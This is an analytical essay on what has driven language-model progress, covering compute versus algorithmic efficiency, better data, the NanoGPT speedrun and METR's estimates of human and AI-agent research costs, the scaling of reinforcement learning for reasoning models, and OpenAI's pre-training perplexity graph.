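Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson make the strongest statistical case for scale in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They analysed how the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 related to training compute, release date and developer. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Compute accounts for 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models. Over the period, improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 7.5, while the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold.

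The 5,000-fold figure is probably much too high for the growth in compute at the frontier. It comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, was already available when Llama 2 came out. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would have grown only about 25-fold in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Combined with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, that would make compute responsible for roughly 60% of the growth in effective compute, and technique for the other 40%.

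Technique matters much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Even within the same company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

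If technique supplies a large part of the growth, that part could have come from many techniques or only a few. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of historical language models, that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months. That pace might suggest a constant stream of inventions, which Gundlach and colleagues tried to find by experiment.

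They began with ablations, in which researchers change one component of a model at a time and measure how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimizers on small models. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of language model that Transformers replaced, was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so the measured gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. Gains in AI therefore don't always multiply as the arithmetic of successive S-curves assumes.

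Including published estimates for other techniques didn't close the gap. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each fragment of text, contribute a factor of about 2. Better data contributes perhaps 3, and better ways of splitting text into fragments about 1.6. They bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

So Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each. Avoidable loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the Transformer's advantage grows as

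C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models reach easily and 29-fold at a lower loss. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017-style components had nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one (0.089 against 0.093), which suggests that the many later refinements help about equally at every scale.

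Replacing Kaplan's scaling law with Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales. Kaplan's law allocated most extra compute (C) to larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text only as C^0.27, whereas the two should grow roughly in proportion. This mistake wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but beyond about 10²³ FLOP the waste grows roughly with the square root of compute.

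Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes supply 88% of the reconstructed gain, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

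If this is right, a single technique can keep producing efficiency gains for years after its invention as long as compute grows, so continued gains don't necessarily require a steady supply of new techniques. Growth needed the Transformer, but it may have needed few other architectural ideas of that size in the following years.

### Exponential progress against one baseline and none against another

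When a technique's gains grow with scale, the measured speed of technical progress also depends on the baseline architecture. If a laboratory builds mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same recipe every year and only increases the compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison progress in technique is zero.

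*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, points out that even if nobody had improved the Transformer since 2018, the usual statistical method would count its growing advantage over the LSTM as further algorithmic progress. A forecaster could mistake this for a stream of discoveries and expect it to continue after compute stopped growing, even though the advantage would stop growing immediately.

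### How far to trust the reconstruction

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the analysis, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and had to be projected across five orders of magnitude to reach the models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they changed the gap by 25% either way and kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. This wide range makes the close match with Ho and colleagues' estimate less impressive. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

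Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 22,000 figure to be explained may also be too high, since Whitfill later argued that biases in the historical data could have inflated it about tenfold.

Other evidence suggests that the reconstruction understates scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, but two studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) found that the gain rises with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

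More compute may also make new techniques easier to find. Forethought argues that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that researchers could hardly miss it. At small scale, the effects of careful tuning might hide the advantage. On this view, new techniques arrive partly because compute grows, which would help explain why they have arrived fairly regularly.

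The biggest limitation of the study by Gundlach and colleagues is that it covers only the network and its basic training recipe. They ran no experiments on data and left out post-training, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

### Better data

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* argues that data accounts for most of the missing progress. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The studies it collects give central estimates between about 3-fold and 20-fold, mostly for pre-training. All of them compare models that companies happened to release, often with uncertain compute figures, rather than using controlled experiments.

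A tenfold gain each year would compound to a million-fold over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks don't look that different. The training material changed much more. Developers went from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and they now spend billions of dollars on expert-written data and RL tasks.

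Distillation, which trains a model on the output of another model (the teacher), can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But these savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher, and they offer little insight into how to build a model better than any existing one.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han compared the effects of changes in data and model design. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025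 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Making both changes together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, again well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. At this scale, the experiment supports the claim that data mattered more than architecture. It does not support a rate of tenfold a year, but it excludes post-training, synthetic data and any gain that appears only in larger models.

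Its result may not hold for the largest models either. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, but large ones can absorb far more text and perform worse when filtering leaves too little to train on. Patel and Han also warn that most of the collections are different selections from the same archive of the web. Improving the filtering of a fixed stock of text yields a series of one-time gains whose total is limited. Their experiment didn't test whether synthetic data can extend the stock, which remains an open question.

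The main contribution of research on model design may have been to make larger training runs possible at all. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for one another, and much of the research has gone into fixing these problems. When progress is divided between compute and efficiency, this work appears as growth in compute, because the developer ends up using more FLOP at about the same efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point about the engineering that keeps larger clusters busy. Scaling up existing methods has therefore always involved a good deal of invention.

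### The bitter lesson and the age of research

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gave the classic argument for relying on compute. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that rely on computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem gain an advantage for a while, but general methods overtake them as computing gets cheaper.

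In the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. He dated the earlier age of research to 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling to 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

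The two positions conflict less than people often suppose. Sutton's lesson is about which ideas succeed, and it doesn't imply that the field can do without new ones. The LSTM experiments fit it well, because the most valuable change in a decade was the Transformer, a general design that gained more from compute than the LSTM did. They give no reason to think that it was the last such design.

Some evidence also supports Sutskever's view. GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor, although the AI publication Transformer reported that it used less pre-training compute. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from mid-2025, yet the best scores had kept rising. The *Gradient Updates* essay also notes a year of improvement with little growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely explanation.

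But companies publish so little about their training runs that larger runs may have gone unnoticed, and the companies' total computing power has kept growing fast. The division into ages is also too simple. Between 2020 and 2025, the supposed age of scaling, researchers corrected the scaling laws, greatly improved the training data and introduced reasoning models.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the time horizon is a power of effective compute, and the horizon now doubles every seven months, its long-run pace. If all progress in technique stopped tomorrow, the new doubling time would depend on how much technique had been contributing:

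| Efficiency gain from technique per year | Share of growth due to compute | Doubling time without new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Dwarkesh Podcast, small pre-training runs) | 78% | 9 months |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 56% | 12 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI newsletter's best guess) | 41% | 17 months |

In every row of the table, growth remains exponential but at a slower rate. The existing evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the scaling claim, in which more compute would keep capability doubling, but each doubling would come later than the trend predicts. The slowdown might be milder than the table suggests, because part of the gain attributed to technique in these estimates comes from old inventions becoming more advantageous at larger scale. The slowdown would be worse if the engineering needed for ever larger training runs also stopped.

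The calculation also assumes that compute keeps growing at its present rate, which may be harder to sustain than the supply of new ideas. If compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar, the 12-month doubling time in the middle row would lengthen to about four years.

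## The NanoGPT speedrun, a documented run of small improvements

If compute and data stopped growing, all further progress would have to come from technique. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has run under roughly those conditions since May 2024. Contestants all use the same eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same text. They publish the code behind nearly every record, so outsiders can see what produced each gain.

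### The contest

The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require the model to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it did not train on. At that loss, it is about as uncertain of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to train. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and almost anything else, but not the stream of text. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance of passing by luck.

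By early 2025 the time was down to 3 minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion fragments of text instead of 10 billion. The text needed fell 14-fold and the time fell 15-fold, so most of the speedup probably came from the model learning more from each fragment, and little from the chips processing fragments faster.

### Where the ideas came from

By April 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. That month, METR rated how non-obvious each change was, with help from Claude Code. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library or tuning a number, and moderate ones, which adapt a technique with some expertise, together gave about a 21-fold speedup. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

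METR also traced where each idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

The shares are calculated from METR's rounded factors. They understate how much invention the speedup required, because the imported techniques had to be invented too. Early contestants were mostly catching up with the wider field. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones.

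That one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced in the third record. An ordinary optimizer can let a few strong directions dominate each update to a matrix of parameters, whereas Muon gives every direction about the same strength. If the proposed update is G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the directions, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Computing UVᵀ exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 2% to the running time. The model then learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text. The record fell from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Improving Muon and spreading its work across the chips produced two more records within two weeks. Together, the three records made training about 1.6 times as fast.

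Record 12 took much less originality but gained more in one step. A contributor moved the model's attention, the part that lets each fragment draw on earlier ones, to FlexAttention, a new tool for computing chosen patterns of attention efficiently. This let the model work with stretches of 64,000 fragments instead of 1,024, and the time fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Most of the ingenuity was in FlexAttention itself, and METR describes the contribution as essentially a migration to a sophisticated library.

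Record 58, Paired Head Attention, was an original idea from later in the speedrun that made training 3.1% faster. Attention layers contain several heads that normally work separately, and this change links them in pairs in some layers. METR found no clear precedent for it. The contributor told METR that it was the only success among about 30 ideas tried over three days of a Christmas break.

### The shape of the record curve

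The contest's timing rules changed after record 21, slightly raising that record's time, so the last row below starts from the revised time. The rates are calculated from the published times.

| Period | Training time | New records | Average speedup per record | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.03 minutes | 11 | 22% | 1.8 months |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 minutes | 9 | 6% | 2.9 months |
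| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 56 | 1.3% | 13 months |

Progress slowed a great deal, both per month and per record. Halving the training time took about three or four records at first and more than 50 in the last period. Progress continued because contestants set far more records, about one every eight days.

Progress in the last period was uneven too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near 3 minutes from January until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The post lists 16 changes, each of which saved an estimated half a second to 4 seconds. One lets every fragment receive information directly from the one before it, which attention had been doing inefficiently. Another changes the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, which saved about 1.5 seconds for reasons that nobody fully understands.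 Most of the changes came from one hobbyist who had been looking at language models outside work for six months.

A reader of the post admitted thinking the contest had saturated after its first 15-fold gain. I think that was a reasonable guess from the curve alone, but it was wrong. The lull is better evidence of how many people were looking for improvements than of how many improvements remained.

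The record time halved in about eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026. It has fallen more slowly since. In June 2026 an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the record by 2.2 seconds, to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. At the pace since March, the time would take roughly 20 months to halve, but three months is a short period, and progress has already stalled and recovered once.

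METR reports two estimates of progress since OpenAI's original GPT-2 of 2019. Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, while Gundlach puts the fall in cost at about 75-fold. Whitfill's figure includes ways of getting more operations per second out of the same chips, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Measured by the number of operations needed, both find that efficiency has improved about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The speedrun's 31-fold gain works out at 6.5-fold a year, but after the early rush its pace slowed to about 1.9-fold a year from February 2025 to March 2026. So once contestants had caught up with the field, they progressed at close to its long-run rate.

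### The cost of one percent

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work each gain had taken, to find out whether the trend had held its pace only because people were working harder and harder on it. It interviewed two contributors who together had set 25 of the 82 records by then. They estimated that six of those records, which gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, took 142 hours of work in total. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews.

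Since about record 19, a 1% speedup has taken around 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, up from about $200 before. The increase came when contestants ran short of techniques to borrow, which fits METR's estimate that invented changes took about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as borrowed ones. METR found no further rise in cost after that, while the training time halved.

METR interprets this using much the same research equation as Whitfill and colleagues, in which the exponent β sets how quickly new gains become harder to find. Each doubling of training speed multiplies the work needed for the next 1% gain by 2^β. If speed doubles and this work stays the same, β must be close to zero, so constant effort would produce exponential growth. Each halving of training time would take about 1,100 hours of work, or about $170,000. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

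In most of the search models described earlier, by contrast, improvements become harder to find unless something replenishes the supply of ideas. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that improvements in their own tools and intuition offset this. New papers and libraries also kept coming out, and three of the six records drew on outside research whose cost METR did not count.

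The finding that effort per record stayed flat is still shaky. The interviews cover few records, and Claude's estimates matched them poorly. For one record, a change to the batch size, the contributor reported 40 hours and Claude estimated about 7. A model that reads only the finished code and its discussion could easily miss a growing number of failed attempts behind each success, and that growth would make β larger.

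Failures take up most of the contributors' time. One contributor spent about 20 hours exploring ideas, most of which failed, before finding the lead for a 0.7% gain. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of a class project by three Yale students, gives an unusually full list of what did not work. The students tried a couple of dozen changes, and about a third failed on the first run. Several optimizers needed longer to warm up than the whole training run of roughly 1,500 steps. Other changes would have saved computation but forced the software to recompile, which took more time than they saved.

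The change that worked removes a redundancy in attention. Part of what a fragment gathers through attention repeats its own contents, v, which the model already has. The students subtracted some of that part from the attention output, y:

y ← y − tanh(α) · ⟨y, v̂⟩ v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and each attention head learns its own α. Subtracting all of it left the loss just above 3.28. Letting each head choose how much to subtract, and using the change in more layers, improved the model enough to stop after 1,410 scheduled steps instead of 1,440. That cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. The students' explanation for their many failures is that a replacement has to beat a part that others have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to beat having nothing there.

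### What AI agents added

METR mainly wanted to compare this human cost with the cost of AI agents. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same speedup. The agent would achieve a larger speedup than a human for the same money only below that budget.

METR started six models from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when retested. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on what a 1% speedup is assumed to cost a human. If it cost $10,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if it cost $1,000, the horizon would be $120.

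Unlike the human gains, the agents' gains also flattened. For the better models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, so every further 1% cost more than the last. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but called the work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the remaining speedup depended on stopping at the exact moment the loss reached the target. METR thinks a better setup would have made the agents cheaper, though probably not much more successful.

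Newer models have gone further on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs and reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. But they relied on published human records for fresh ideas, and when told to use only new ideas, they could not improve on their starting point.

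In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. It did this by carefully combining and tuning known ideas. None of the 153 runs, across 18 models, produced a fundamentally new method.

The same runs show why it is hard to count techniques. Kimi K3 deleted two changes that had helped it set its previous best, because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together but did harm separately. A list of records therefore gives each technique's gain when it was added, which can differ a lot from what it contributes to the final recipe.

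### From a small model to large ones

The speedrun measures how fast developers can train a model to a fixed level of performance, so its 31-fold gain does not mean a 31-fold gain in capability. By the scaling law for compute given earlier, a 31-fold gain in efficiency would cut a model's avoidable loss by about 40%, if the gain carried over in full. The rules exclude post-training and better training text, which has probably mattered more than network design in recent years. A contest with a 124-million-parameter model can also easily miss improvements whose benefit depends on scale.

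Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan reports that scaling the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the small model's speedup at the time, which was about 3.5-fold. Muon has been used in much larger, commercial-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, call it the most notable of the speedrun's inventions to generalise. Jordan expects less to carry over from changes that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the size of its output scores. Record 18 cut the training time by about 5% solely by lowering that cap from 30 to 15.

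## Whether reasoning models brought a one-time jump or a faster trend

The speedrun's rules leave out post-training, where developers have made their biggest recent change of method, the reinforcement learning (RL) behind reasoning models. Capability has grown about twice as fast since roughly the time those models appeared, both on METR's chart and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That speed-up could be a lasting change in the trend or one large gain spread over several models. One reason to suspect a one-time gain is that RL used very little compute when developers started to scale it up.

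### How RL outgrew everything else

Say that pre-training a model takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. Multiplying the RL by ten then adds only 9% to the training bill. The same step costs more each time a developer repeats it:

| RL compute (pre-training = 100) | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |
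| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2× |

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), used this arithmetic to argue that RL had nearly run out of gains that take little extra compute. In his illustration, OpenAI moved from the first row to the second between o1 and o3. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pre-training, as in the third row.

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. This is possible if RL started at a millionth of the cost of pre-training, because the increase would then make the two equal. A second millionfold increase would raise the total to about a million times the cost of pre-training alone, or half a million times the doubled cost. Ord rounds this to a millionfold increase.

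While RL used a small share of training compute, it could grow far faster than the total. Ord reckons that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and that GPT-5's results are consistent with another tenfold increase. OpenAI released the three models about four months apart, so RL compute was growing roughly 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute for leading models grew fivefold. Once RL takes up a large share of training, it can grow only about as fast as the total. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold a year is less than a quarter of the earlier rate. Models would keep their earlier gains, but RL would add much less each year.

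How much less depends on the gain from each tenfold increase, and Ord is pessimistic about that gain. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The training curve for o3 is consistent with this, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

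Ord then compared RL with pre-training, where compute grew about 100-fold between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4. Earlier estimates equated each such jump with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, matching that jump takes a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 might be affordable, but that scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

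These slopes come from very few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points this out and adds that a better RL method can change the slope. In one set of much smaller-scale experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and the millionfold increase to 1,000-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a tiny part of the total cost, so the early curves probably understate what more careful use of that compute could achieve.

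RL is an inefficient way to learn, because a long attempt at a task may produce only a pass or a fail. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the information a model can learn from per hour of training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less than in pre-training. But if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would only shift sideways on a logarithmic chart. The inefficiency explains why RL takes so much compute, but it would explain a shallow slope only if it grew as training went on.

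### Paying for longer answers

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement came from RL training and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

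| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's and cost about 30 times as much. Leading companies already spent more on running their models than on training them, so Ord thought this extra cost would soon limit progress.

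RL still mattered to the results in the table, because without it the model could not have used the extra length. The table covers only the first step, from a model without RL to a model with it. We would learn much more about a lasting trend from knowing whether later rounds of RL raise the whole line or only let models write still more, but Ord says that outsiders lack the data to check.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising costs can have a harmless explanation, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them. The relevant number is therefore the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost.

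Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $5. If a newer agent does a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% of what the programmer would. Progress of that kind can continue indefinitely without making agents more expensive than programmers. If the newer agent instead costs $50 for a one-hour task, it already costs half as much as the programmer, and one more doubling would erase its price advantage, so the gain from spending more would be a one-time gain.

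Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, with exceptions such as the methods that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But his charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data. Ord accepts the same test. If tasks get three times longer each year and costs also triple, agents stay equally competitive, and they become less so only if costs grow faster than task length. METR's published cost curves can't settle whether that is happening. In a comment under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt notes that the curves show what an agent has achieved when it is cut off early, which may be much less than it could have achieved if it had planned for a small budget.

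The cost of achieving a given result also falls after AI first achieves it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, and estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later.

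That weakens the argument for a hard limit on inference. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, a developer can increase the work done per task by about as much without charging more. The savings come from distillation, more concise reasoning, faster ways to run the network and better chips. So inference can keep contributing to growth, but most of the things that make it cheaper are new techniques.

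### Taking the written reasoning away

If reasoning caused the speed-up, the trend should be slower with reasoning switched off. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), using 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to make the models answer questions from 43 benchmarks directly, without writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT). For each question, they measured or estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator, and then fitted a logistic curve as METR does.

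Without written reasoning, the time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days), and GPT-5.5 reaches about 3 minutes. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for agents that can reason in writing, so the horizon grows about fourfold a year with written reasoning and twofold without it. The two trends separate after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

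With reasoning switched off, growth continues at about half the speed. If reasoning had brought only a single gain, the trends with and without it would afterwards run parallel on a logarithmic chart. At the central estimates, the gap between them instead doubles every year, so reasoning has kept adding to growth. However, the gap would also widen while RL was still catching up with pre-training, and would stop widening once RL had caught up.

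The difference in speed is uncertain, because the interval for the slower trend includes 182 days. A second measure gives a narrower interval. Ward and colleagues had the small reasoning model o3-mini attempt each question eight times, and measured the question's difficulty by the fewest tokens the model needed for a correct answer. On that scale the doubling time is 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571. But this measure uses tokens instead of human time, and the interval leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

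The two trends also come from different tasks. METR tests agents with tools on software projects, while most of the 43 benchmarks consist of separate questions about subjects from mathematics to general knowledge. GPT-5.5's 3 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours are therefore not on the same scale, and their ratio would not measure how much reasoning contributed.

The 373-day doubling time also does not measure how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models. A model trained to write out its reasoning may do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately. But RL may also have improved its immediate answers, although Epoch AI thinks RL does not drive the trend in unwritten reasoning. And without reasoning models, developers would have spent the same money and chips on something else.

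### What happened to the base models

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but hasn't yet gone through RL, so its loss measures progress that doesn't come from longer answers. Ord's argument relied partly on the widespread belief that this progress had stalled. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made it possible to check that belief, at least for one company.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss used in the scaling laws. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's code that the models did not train on, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an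 AI speed limit*.

On OpenAI's graph, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for an improvement with the much larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and went below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. The loss fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4 to that model, nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of that 0.15 drop came in 2026.

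So people who said in 2025 that base models had leveled off were right about OpenAI's recent models, but pre-training had not reached its limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued in October 2025 that the leveling off was a pause, caused partly by a shortage of chips. The article includes an estimate that a training run in line with earlier GPT releases would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. RL was a cheaper way to improve models in the meantime.

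During that pause the time horizon kept growing without slowing. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it rose about 61-fold in 29 months on METR's new suite, doubling every five months. If the graph is right, OpenAI achieved this with base models that predicted the company's code hardly any better than GPT-4 had, which makes it the clearest recent case in AI of one method taking over when another stalled.

The graph may be misleading, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each token now holds more text and is harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later scores would look too high and some of the flat stretch might be an illusion. But the steep fall in 2026 came long after the switch. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI has only a small amount of text to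 test on.

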